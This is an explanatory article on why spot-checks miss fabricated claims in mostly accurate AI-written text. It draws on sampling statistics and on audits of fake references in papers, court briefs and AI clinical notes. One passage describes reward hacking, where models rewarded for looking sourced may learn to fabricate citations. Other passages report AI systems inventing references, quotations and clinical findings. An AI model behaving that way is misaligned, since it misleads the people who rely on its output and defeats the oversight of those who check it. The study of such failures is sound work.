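# Why spot-checks miss fabricated details in mostly accurate text, and what kinds of checking work better

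## What is a mixed output, and what does a spot-check assume?

A mixed output is a text in which most claims are accurate and some are fabricated. Any text can be mixed, but the problem has become pressing because many people now get answers, reports and citation lists from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and research assistants. These models produce invented book titles the same way they produce real ones, by generating words that are likely to follow the words before them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares this process to a very advanced version of a smartphone's autocomplete. AI researchers call the invented details hallucinations. Few readers have time to check everything in a long text, so they spot-check it by looking up a few claims and accepting the rest if those are true. This works poorly on mixed outputs, for both arithmetic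 and psychological reasons.

### A briefing of 100 claims

Suppose that an AI system writes a briefing on the history of sampling inspection, the practice of judging a batch of goods by testing some of them. The briefing contains 100 claims, of which 97 are accurate and 3 are fabricated. Five of the hundred read as follows:

- Claim 12: The US military used acceptance sampling to test bullets during the Second World War.
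- Claim 31: MIL-STD-105D, a US military standard for sampling inspection, dates from 29 April 1963.
- Claim 47: Harold Dodge argued against fixed sample sizes in his 1954 book *The Economics of the Small Lot*.
- Claim 52: In 1969 Dodge distinguished acceptance quality control from acceptance sampling.
- Claim 73: In 1989 Ed Schilling compared a single sampling plan to a lone sniper.

Claim 47 is false. Dodge was a real engineer who popularised acceptance sampling with Harry Romig, but he did not write the book the claim attributes to him. The bullets, the 1969 remark and the sniper all appear in *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 1963 date is on the cover of the next edition of the standard, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989),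 or MIL-STD-105E. Nothing in the wording of claim 47 shows that it is false. It has a name, a year and a fitting subject, like the claims around it, and its supposed author appears again in a true claim soon afterwards. The other two fabrications in the briefing are a "Halvorsen Commission on Ammunition Testing", which never existed, and a survey of 212 factories that nobody carried out.

A sentence is too large a unit for counting claims. "The Department of Defense replaced its 1963 standard on 10 May 1989" contains two dates and a statement that one edition replaced another, and any of these could be wrong while the others are right. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same unit, which they called an "atomic fact", in *FACTSCORE*, a method for scoring the accuracy of AI-written biographies. They checked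 whether a chosen reference source, in their case Wikipedia, supported each atomic fact. A true statement fails this test if it is missing from the reference source. A fabricated claim has no basis in any source or fact. The definition does not require intent, so claim 47 would count as fabricated even though nobody set out to deceive.

Prevalence is the share of items that are false, which is 3 percent in the briefing. Quality engineers call the corresponding share of defective units in a lot the fraction defective. Prevalence can also be measured across a stream of texts. If one briefing in twenty contains a fabricated claim, the prevalence of faulty briefings is 5 percent, however many false claims each one contains.

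Sensitivity is the probability that a checker who examines a false claim recognises it as false. If ten people look into claim 47 and six of them conclude that the book does not exist, their sensitivity on that claim is 60 percent. It applies only to claims that somebody examines. Suppose a reader spot-checks the briefing by looking up ten claims, finds all ten true and forwards the whole briefing to a colleague as reliable. If claim 47 was not among the ten, the reader would have missed it even with perfect sensitivity.

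### Four kinds of fault

False claims differ in how much real material they contain. The Halvorsen Commission is invented outright. Ansari gives a scholarly example, an article titled "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting" in an "International Journal of Financial Technology". The article, its authors and the journal are all imaginary.

Claim 47 mixes real and invented details by crediting a real author with a book that does not exist. The reverse also happens, when a real paper is cited with the wrong authors or a link to a different paper. However, a wrong detail is not always invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes a reference that credits a 2023 feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A." instead of its two writers. The name matches the credit of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the most likely cause is that someone copied a faulty database record.

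A writer can also cite a real source for something that is not in it. One example is the sentence "MIL-STD-105E entitles suppliers to deliver a small share of defective units". The text of the standard expressly denies suppliers this right, but the sentence sounds right because the standard's sampling plans do let through lots with a few defective units. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an incorrect citation as one where the passage in the cited work does not support the sentence that cites it. Its examples include a changed number (30 percent of participants becomes 50 percent), a reversed finding, and a result about Twitter extended to all social media. Sometimes the cited paper supports half of the sentence and contains nothing on the other half.

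The remaining fault is a correct figure attributed to the wrong source. For example, a text might say that "the US Department of Agriculture's sampling plans start at an acceptable defect level of 0.01 percent." That figure is real, but it comes from the military standard, and the lowest level that USDA (2010) lists is 0.065 percent. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines this fault in papers by AI agents that run their own experiments. It uses "fabrication" only for a number that no experiment produced, and "misattribution" for a number that an experiment did produce but that the paper reports for a different experiment, metric or run. Each name and number in a misattribution may be real, and only the link between them has no basis. The same is true of many citations that credit a real source with something it does not contain.

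The most common quick check is to search for whether an item exists. This works well when the item is entirely invented, like the Halvorsen Commission, for which a search returns nothing. For claim 47, the result depends on what the checker types. Searching for "Harold Dodge" brings up a real engineer, and only a search for the author and title together reveals the problem with the book. A link can also mislead, because a reader who clicks on it and sees a real paper may not notice that the title and authors differ from those in the citation. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) therefore separates an existence check from a second check that compares authors, year and venue with the index record.

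Neither check catches a real source that does not support the claim. MIL-STD-105E exists and its details are correct, so someone has to open it and read the relevant paragraph. Searching for a misattributed figure is misleading, because the search will find the figure and appear to confirm the claim. Searches can also miss real references. Ali and Elawady point out that indexes have gaps, and they advise examiners to review a missing reference by hand before rejecting it.

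### What a spot-check assumes

Industrial inspectors have long used a formal version of the spot-check. NIST explains it with the wartime bullets. If the army had tested every bullet, it would have had none left to ship, but if it had tested none, some might have failed in battle. Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot and accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the result. Inspectors sample because testing destroys the goods, or because testing everything would cost too much or take too long. Looking up a claim does not destroy it, so the only reasons to sample a text are cost and time.

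Someone who accepts the briefing after checking ten of its hundred claims assumes that the ten represent the other ninety, that the checker would have caught any false claim among the ten, and that each claim that passes is evidence about the unchecked claims. These assumptions are reasonable for goods from one production line.

A factory can arrange for its samples to be representative. The Department of Defense asks that each lot consist, as far as practicable, of units of a single type, "manufactured under essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". Inspectors then draw units at random, without regard to their quality. Standards differ somewhat on how strict the draw has to be. USDA warns that haphazard choice is generally not enough to guarantee randomness and recommends devices such as tables of random numbers. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB,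 which oversees the auditors of US public companies, allows haphazard selection but requires that every item have a chance of being selected.

The claims in an AI-written text may have been produced in different ways. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Typically, some agents condense web pages, others write notes from the condensed versions, and another assembles the notes into a report. The agents may run on different models, and some make far more mistakes than others. One sentence in the report may follow a web page almost word for word, while the next has been rewritten several times. Accuracy can vary even when a single model writes the whole text. Min and colleagues found more errors in biographies of obscure people than in those of famous people, and more towards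 the end of a biography than at the start.

The military standard's remedy for an uneven lot is to divide it into sub-lots and sample each in proportion to its size. A reader could try this with a briefing, section by section, but the text seldom shows which claims came directly from a source and which the model filled in. Few readers pick the claims they check at random, either.

Quality engineers already distrust the assumption that a checker will recognise a false claim. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) write in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that traditional sampling theory assumes the inspector catches every defective unit in the sample and rejects no good one. Real inspectors miss defects, so sampling plans let through bad lots more often than their designers calculated. The PCAOB's auditing standards, in the wording in force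 until 15 December 2026, distinguish sampling risk, the danger that the sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor's failure to recognise an error in a document they have examined. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not nonsampling risk.

Still, a factory inspector usually has a written requirement and often a gauge, and the cartridge either fits or does not. Someone checking a text has to work out what is true and how much checking is enough. Ansari lists the shortcuts a hurried reviewer might take: checking whether the title suits the field, whether the link opens, and whether the names are familiar. Claim 47 would pass the checks on its subject and its author. The same person may thus have high sensitivity to wholly invented items and almost none to misattributed figures, so a single number for the checker's skill can mislead.

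A spot-check also assumes that the claims that passed are evidence about the unchecked ones. On a production line, a worn tool or a wrong setting spoils many units, so good units in the sample are a sign that the tool and the setting are in order. The military standard applies this reasoning by letting inspectors switch to reduced inspection when at least ten lots in a row have passed, the sample results have been good enough and production is steady. They must return to normal inspection if production becomes irregular. The plans are meant mainly for a continuing series of lots, and the standard calls for extra care with an isolated one. A briefing requested once, on one subject, is closer to an isolated lot.

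Accurate claims in a text have common causes too, such as a capable model or good sources, so a reader who checks ten random claims and finds them true learns that most of the text is probably accurate. This conclusion is correct for the briefing, since 97 percent of it is accurate. The mistake is to go from "most of these claims are true" to "I can rely on this one". Dodge's 1969 remark is genuine, but a reader who confirms it learns almost nothing about whether he published a book in 1954. Acceptance sampling is used to decide whether a lot has few enough defects, and a buyer of cartridges may be content with a low rate of duds, but the accuracy of the other 97 claims doesn't help someone who repeats claim 47 in a lecture or a court filing.

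Training AI systems involves the same assumptions. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and turn their preferences into a reward, which trains the model to give the kind of answer people approve. An evaluator who approves an answer after checking two of its twelve citations also rewards the ten unchecked ones. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check, and that most training pipelines omit the check because it is expensive. The reward then goes to answers that look sourced, whether or not they are. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a stand-in for the real aim, such as looking sourced, while doing worse at the aim itself. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that this pressure causes models to fabricate,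 and proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The problem belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate alone.

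## How often do mixed outputs occur, and which ones have got past reviewers?

The briefing's prevalence of 3 percent was only an illustration. Measuring the real figure requires checking every claim in a large number of texts, which few people have done. The largest counts cover references, because a program can look up a title in an index much more easily than it can check a sentence against evidence.

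### Fabricated references in scientific papers

GPTZero, a Canadian company that makes AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research, and between three and five expert reviewers had read each paper. The software flagged references that it could not find by searching the web, looking in academic databases or following the reference's own link. People at the company then went through the flagged references by hand and confirmed 100 fabrications in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. Ansari sorted the 100 by their most obvious fault:

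| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented outright | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a fabricated link |
| Real item with corrupted details | 27 | A real paper on machine reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Working identifier for a different paper | 4 | A preprint number that leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
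| Unfilled template | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" as the authors |
| Plausible title of a work that does not exist | 1 | A 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2, apparently credited to a real researcher in that field |

Ansari sorted the references alone and sometimes found it hard to tell invented ones from corrupted ones, so the shares are approximate. Of the 53 affected papers, 49 contained one or two fabrications, and the worst contained 13.

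The two unfilled templates are the best clue to how much checking the reviewers did. "Firstname Lastname" is obviously not a person, yet both entries reached publication. Ansari concludes that reviewers at such conferences don't normally check citations. If so, reviewers probably never examined most of the 100 references, and we can learn little from them about how well reviewers spot fabricated references when they do check. The scan also covered only accepted papers, so it would miss any paper that reviewers had rejected for its false references. At ICLR 2026, another AI conference, GPTZero found more than 50 fabricated references in papers still under review. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

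GPTZero's check misses citations to real papers that do not support the sentences citing them, so NeurIPS papers probably contain more than 100 faulty citations.

Later counts suggest that fabricated references are becoming more common. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education, examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were fabricated. All 30 appeared in the most recent papers. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread over seven publications. One of the 30 credits a 2023 paper to four prominent scholars in the field who did not write it and wrote nothing else together that year.

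In medicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In all, the team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

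Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found much higher numbers. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in two large indexes, then in Google Scholar. Typing errors and obscure sources left some references unmatched even before chatbots existed, so they treated the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to language models. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles; 0.39 percent on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review; and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a similar server for the social sciences. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections they studied would have gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

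Both audits cover PubMed Central, so they can be compared. Topaz's team found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from the archive have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 percent comes to nearly 1,400 references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz's audit, according to Practical Neurology, excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which many invented articles presumably lack. The team also estimated how many of its flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors have begun to cite more real sources that the indexes do not cover. Zhao's team still considers it a lower bound, because they tested only whether titles exist.

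The excess is spread thinly across papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10 percent of references match nothing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing grew by only 0.1 points. ArXiv papers average about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39 percent means roughly one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models produce a mixture of real and invented references and that authors adopt some without fully checking them.

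Few of these references get caught later. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. Nobody knows whether reviewers caught the other 14.7 percent or the authors dropped them while revising for other reasons. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the published papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

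It is harder to say how many of the fabrications came from AI. Topaz's team could not determine the cause and named paper mills (businesses that produce fake papers for sale) and deliberate misconduct as alternatives to careless use of AI. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence, because the rise followed the spread of chatbots and is larger in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing, but this correlation does not identify the origin of any single reference. One of the NeurIPS fabrications had already appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. Ansari thinks the model learned it there, but a human author could have copied it just as easily.

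### Government reports and other single documents

Fabricated citations have also turned up in government and consultancy reports. Ansari mentions the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, whose false citations were discovered only after publication, and a report for which Deloitte Australia had to refund A$98,000. Ansari does not say how many references either report had or how many were false, so we cannot calculate a rate of fabrication from either case.

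Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in a higher education journal with 31 references, of which at least nine do not exist or have the wrong journal or authors. HealthDay quotes Topaz describing a medical paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. Both lists contain far more false references than the typical affected paper, which may be why people noticed them. A list with one false reference among 30 is less likely to attract attention, so readers who judge by well-known cases will overestimate how many false claims a typical mixed output contains.

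### AI-written clinical notes

AI note-takers, or ambient scribes, listen to a medical consultation and draft the note that the clinician signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and examined the resulting 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 came from a collection of US outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

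An AI model searched every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on to two AI reviewers, which were told to reject any finding they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all notes. The rate ranged from 21.3 to 42.3 percent across products.

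Only some of these failures are fabrications. About 29 percent of the findings were additions, meaning the note contained something the consultation did not. Another 33 percent were details recorded wrongly, such as a halved dose of paracetamol, and 23 percent were omissions, which the same team studies in a separate benchmark. The products had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8 percent.

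The clearest fabrications are physical examinations that could not have happened. Two of the products recorded examination findings for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues count 42 such findings from ten consultations but estimate that only about 13 are distinct, because repeated searches often picked up the same error. They give no rate because they do not know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone. In other notes, the software filled gaps in the recording. One patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor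 to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The reported failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues had a model review the candidate errors from 115 of the notes again and keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The share of notes with a failure rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent. Two clinicians also judged samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had accepted. One upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings and the other upheld 12 of 12, but they also upheld every rejected finding they saw. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean nearly all the flagged errors are real or that clinicians tend to agree with a flag.

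Nobody asked a clinician to review and sign these notes, so the census does not show how many of the errors would have reached a patient's record. It also does not compare the products with human note-takers. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. Physicians presumably do not hallucinate the way language models do, so some of what such audits count may be ordinary human error or the result of a strict standard. The nearest equivalent to the briefing's 3 percent comes from a vendor-affiliated study that Fox and colleagues also cite, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent.

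### Court filings

Courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material by November 2026, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The count comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

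This number can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. A case enters the database only after an opponent or a judge has spotted the problem and the court has written about it. The total could grow because AI tools invent more citations, more people use the tools, or judges and opposing lawyers have started checking for false citations.

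The best-known cases involve decisions that do not exist, but lawyers have also cited real decisions for points they do not support. Hicks notes that a lookup cannot detect this second kind of error. It was part of the problem in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to the judge's letter to the lawyers (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January 2026 after revising its text with an AI tool. Five days later, the other side reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version the next day, but they had kept the false statements and only removed the quotation marks around them.

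For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, to support the claim that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in others' interests) nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. Will found no such claim in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The lawyers had assured the court that their authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but the second assurance was false at least for *Perconti*.

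The lawyers admitted they had not verified the citations before filing and blamed a paralegal's review. Markus Brinsa, a consultant, adds in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left citation checking to a junior attorney and the paralegal. The court fined that lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

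Court decisions seldom record what a checker looked at, but a California appeal court did so in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which Eugene Volokh quotes in a July 2026 article for Reason. A paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft of the brief. The lawyer then used AI to add quotations during breaks in another trial and asked her to verify them, but she understood that he had already done so. The new quotations were fictitious, and the court ordered him to pay $1,500. The paralegal's earlier check was no evidence that quotations the AI added later were real. The judges thought the lawyer should have been suspicious, because the quotations supported exactly the point he needed to make and he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court.

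## What is the chance that a sample of claims catches a fabrication?

Suppose a reader picks ten claims at random from the 100-claim briefing and recognises any false claim among them. These conditions are close to ideal for a spot-check, yet the reader will miss all three fabrications 73 percent of the time.

To see why, follow the fabrications one at a time. Ninety of the briefing's 100 places are outside the sample, so the first fabrication escapes with a probability of 90/100. Of the 99 remaining places, 89 are outside the sample, so the second escapes with a probability of 89/99, and the third with 88/98. Multiplying the three gives 0.727. In general, if a text has N claims, k of them false, and a reader draws n at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

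C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample the reader could draw, and the top counts the samples that consist entirely of true claims.

The table shows the chance of catching at least one fabrication in a briefing of 100 claims. The middle columns are for a checker who recognises every false claim they examine, and the last column is for one who recognises only half.

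| Claims checked | Three false | One false | Three false, sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 10% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 20% | 27% |
| 50 | 88% | 50% | 58% |
| 63 | 95% | 63% | 68% |
| 95 | over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

If three of a text's 100 claims are fabricated, a checker has to check 63 random claims for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fabrication. A sample that size contains all three only a quarter of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding all three requires checking 99 claims. If only one claim is fabricated, a 95 percent chance of catching it requires checking 95.

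Longer texts do not need proportionally larger samples if the share of false claims stays the same. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for evaluators at the GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, rejects the idea that a sample must be a certain percentage of the whole. In a report of 1,000 claims with 30 fabrications, a reader needs 94 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. For very large populations, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives a simpler formula for the chance of finding at least one violation, 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the violation rate and n is the number of samples. At a rate of 3 percent, a 95 percent chance takes 99 checks. However, if the 1,000-claim report contains only three fabrications, the reader needs 631 checks for the same chance.

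Spot-checks usually catch texts with many fabrications. In the medical paper that Topaz described, 18 of 30 references were fake, and checking three at random would have caught at least one fake 95 percent of the time. If only one had been fake, checking three would have caught it 10 percent of the time.

### A checker who misses some false claims

If a checker catches half of the fabrications they examine (a sensitivity of 50 percent), ten checks find nothing 86 percent of the time, usually because the sample contains no fabrication.

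Even when all 100 claims are checked, the checker can still miss fabrications. A checker who recognizes each fabrication half the time has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of finding all three and the same chance of finding none, and on average leaves 1.5 in the text. A checker who examines every claim must recognize each fabrication at least about 63 percent of the time to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the three.

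The same arithmetic applies to inspecting traded animals. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, gives the example of a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of which carry a dangerous fungus. With a perfect test, inspectors need to swab 63 salamanders for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one infected animal. With a test that detects 80 percent of infections, they need to swab 79.

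An automatic check can have low sensitivity too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, by H. Kemal İlter, examined all 9,281 references in 50 survey papers about language models. The first automatic pass reported only five of the 13 references that İlter later judged fabricated, a sensitivity of 38 percent. The program classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. The true sensitivity could be lower, because both the program and İlter may have missed other fabrications.

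These calculations use a single sensitivity, although sensitivity varies with the kind of fault. People may also become worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. A second check by the same person adds little if they would make the same mistake again.

### What ten clean checks prove

When ten sampled claims all prove true, the chance that the briefing is free of fabrications also depends on how common faulty briefings are, so it can't be calculated from the sampling formula alone. Suppose 20 percent of a system's briefings contain three fabrications each and the rest contain none. Out of 1,000 briefings, 200 are faulty, and even with error-free checking of ten random claims, about 145 of those pass. All 800 sound briefings pass too, so about 15 percent of the 945 that pass are faulty. Ten clean checks therefore lower the chance that a briefing is faulty only from 20 to 15 percent.

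This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the share of briefings that are faulty and m is the chance that a faulty one passes, the probability that a briefing is faulty after a clean sample is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a text contains fabrications is initially p = 0.2, and the chance that a sample misses them all is m = 0.727. A clean sample then lowers the probability of fabrication to 15.4 percent. If the checker recognizes only half of the fabrications it examines, m rises to 0.857 and the probability falls only to about 18 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 65 clean checks, even if the checker recognizes every fabrication it examines.

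The 20 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of the briefings were faulty, a briefing that passed ten checks would still have a 42 percent chance of being faulty. If only 2 percent were faulty, that chance would be 1.5 percent. A reader therefore needs to know something about the system's record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events not yet seen in the data, recommends using all the available information to set the starting estimate. It warns that deliberately cautious assumptions can backfire when someone uses the results to make a decision.

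The check gives the reader even less information about a particular unchecked claim. Ten clean checks elsewhere in the briefing lower the chance that claim 47 is false from 0.6 percent (20 percent times 3 in 100) to 0.5 percent.

### Errors that come in clusters

How much a clean sample reveals depends on how errors are distributed across briefings. Two systems might both average three false claims per 100-claim briefing. If the first puts exactly three in every briefing, a clean sample is no evidence that a briefing is free of errors, because none are. If the second puts 30 in one briefing out of ten and none in the others, checking ten random claims per briefing catches 98 percent of the bad ones, and a clean sample lowers the probability that a briefing is bad from 10 percent to about 0.25 percent.

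Fabricated references cluster in a few papers. Eleven of the 13 that İlter found were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none. If the 13 had been spread at random across 50 papers of equal length, 11 or 12 papers would have contained at least one. The two worst papers also had many other faulty references. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 fabricated references, seven of them in one paper.

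Finding one fabrication is good reason to look for more. GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS papers found only about 0.02 confirmed fabrications per paper, but Ansari calculates an average of 1.89 among the papers that had any. He suspects most of the authors used AI to fill gaps or polish citations, while a few relied on it throughout, but he infers this from the counts and did not ask them.

Real clusters are usually much smaller than 30 in 100, so a clean sample remains weak evidence. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the 4,046 fabricated references in Topaz's medical audit were spread over 2,810 papers, about 1.4 per affected paper. Even İlter's two worst papers had only seven fabrications among 336 references and four among 194. Ten random checks of either paper would have caught a fabrication only 19 percent of the time. Another paper had one fabrication among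 315 references, and ten checks would have found it 3 percent of the time.

Clustering within a text affects the chance of catching a fabrication only if the reader doesn't choose claims at random. Suppose all three of the briefing's fabrications are in one of its ten sections. A random sample of ten claims still includes at least one of them 27 percent of the time, because their location doesn't affect the formula. Someone who checks one whole section has only a 10 percent chance of picking the right one, but will then find all three. Once a reader has found a fabrication, its details may lead to others. In one of İlter's papers, the same two invented co-authors appeared on two references, so a search for their names would have turned up both.

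### What sampling does well

Sampling is a good way to measure how often a system makes mistakes. If an evaluator checks 1,000 random claims from thousands of briefings and finds 30 false, the system's error rate is probably between 2 and 4 percent. This estimate is useful for comparing two systems or seeing whether a new version is better.

A sample with no errors still puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule for surgeons who reported operations without complications. If something has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which n clean trials in a row would have a 5 percent chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the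 natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n. An evaluator who checks 300 random claims and finds no fabrication can therefore be 95 percent confident that the system's fabrication rate is below 1 percent.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule only for more than 30 trials, but the exact sampling formula works for smaller numbers. If ten claims checked from the 100-claim briefing are all accurate, that rules out 25 or more fabrications at the same level of confidence. A briefing with 24 would still pass more than 5 percent of the time.

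A rate estimate also requires an accurate check. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced. He repeated the audit after a reader's question and withdrew the figure in November. His software had garbled many references when extracting them from PDF files, and none of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. The new audit used the papers' source files and found a rate of 0.14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the references as independent. Without the two worst papers, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, so a different set of 50 papers could easily have produced a different result.

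Even a low error rate can leave many texts with a fabrication. If one claim in 1,000 is false and errors occur independently, nearly one in ten briefings of 100 claims will contain at least one fabrication. That may be acceptable to someone choosing a system for a large office, but not to a lawyer about to sign a particular brief.

### Where industry stops sampling

A checker could treat the briefing as a lot of 100 items and use an acceptance-sampling plan from a table in GAO's guide, testing 16 items and accepting the lot if all 16 are good. The plan is designed to reject lots with about 12 percent defective items, and does so roughly nine times in ten. It would pass the briefing, with its three fabrications, 59 percent of the time. The plan is still working as intended, because its purpose is to keep out bad lots and, as NIST points out, not to estimate a lot's quality.

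Auditors looking for something rare and serious, such as fraud, use discovery sampling. They choose an error rate they would find intolerable and draw a sample large enough to be likely to include at least one error if the rate is that high. In GAO's example, there are 500 items and the intolerable rate is 1 percent, or five errors. The auditors need to sample 225 items to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If they find an error, they can extend the review, perhaps to all 500 items. If they find none, they conclude that the rate is below 1 percent, but they can't rule out errors entirely because up to four could remain.

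The standards restrict sampling where even one error would be too many. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself make the accounts materially wrong. For critical characteristics, *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard for accepting products, normally requires manufacturers to screen every unit automatically or use a fail-safe process. They use sampling only to verify that the screening works. If a critical fault turns up, they must find the cause and screen all available units.

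Screening every unit catches only the defects that the inspection can detect. *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, a US ammunition specification, says that for critical defects, the defect rate multiplied by the error rate of the inspection equipment should be below one in a million. If 1 percent of units have the defect, the equipment should miss fewer than one defect in 10,000. By the same calculation, if 3 percent of the claims in a briefing are false and a checker catches half of them, 15,000 false claims per million would remain.

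### How long is it worth checking?

Few readers can check everything they read this thoroughly, so they need a way to decide when to stop. The mathematician B. O. Koopman studied a similar question for the US Navy in the 1940s. He worked out how the chance of finding a target grows with the time spent looking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies Koopman's theory to people who check AI drafts.

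In Lijo's model, a draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is one, a checker takes an average of κ (kappa) minutes to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This is Koopman's exponential detection law. If κ is five minutes, the checker has a 63 percent chance of finding the defect in the first five minutes, and each further five minutes catches 63 percent of the remaining defects, so additional checking has diminishing returns.

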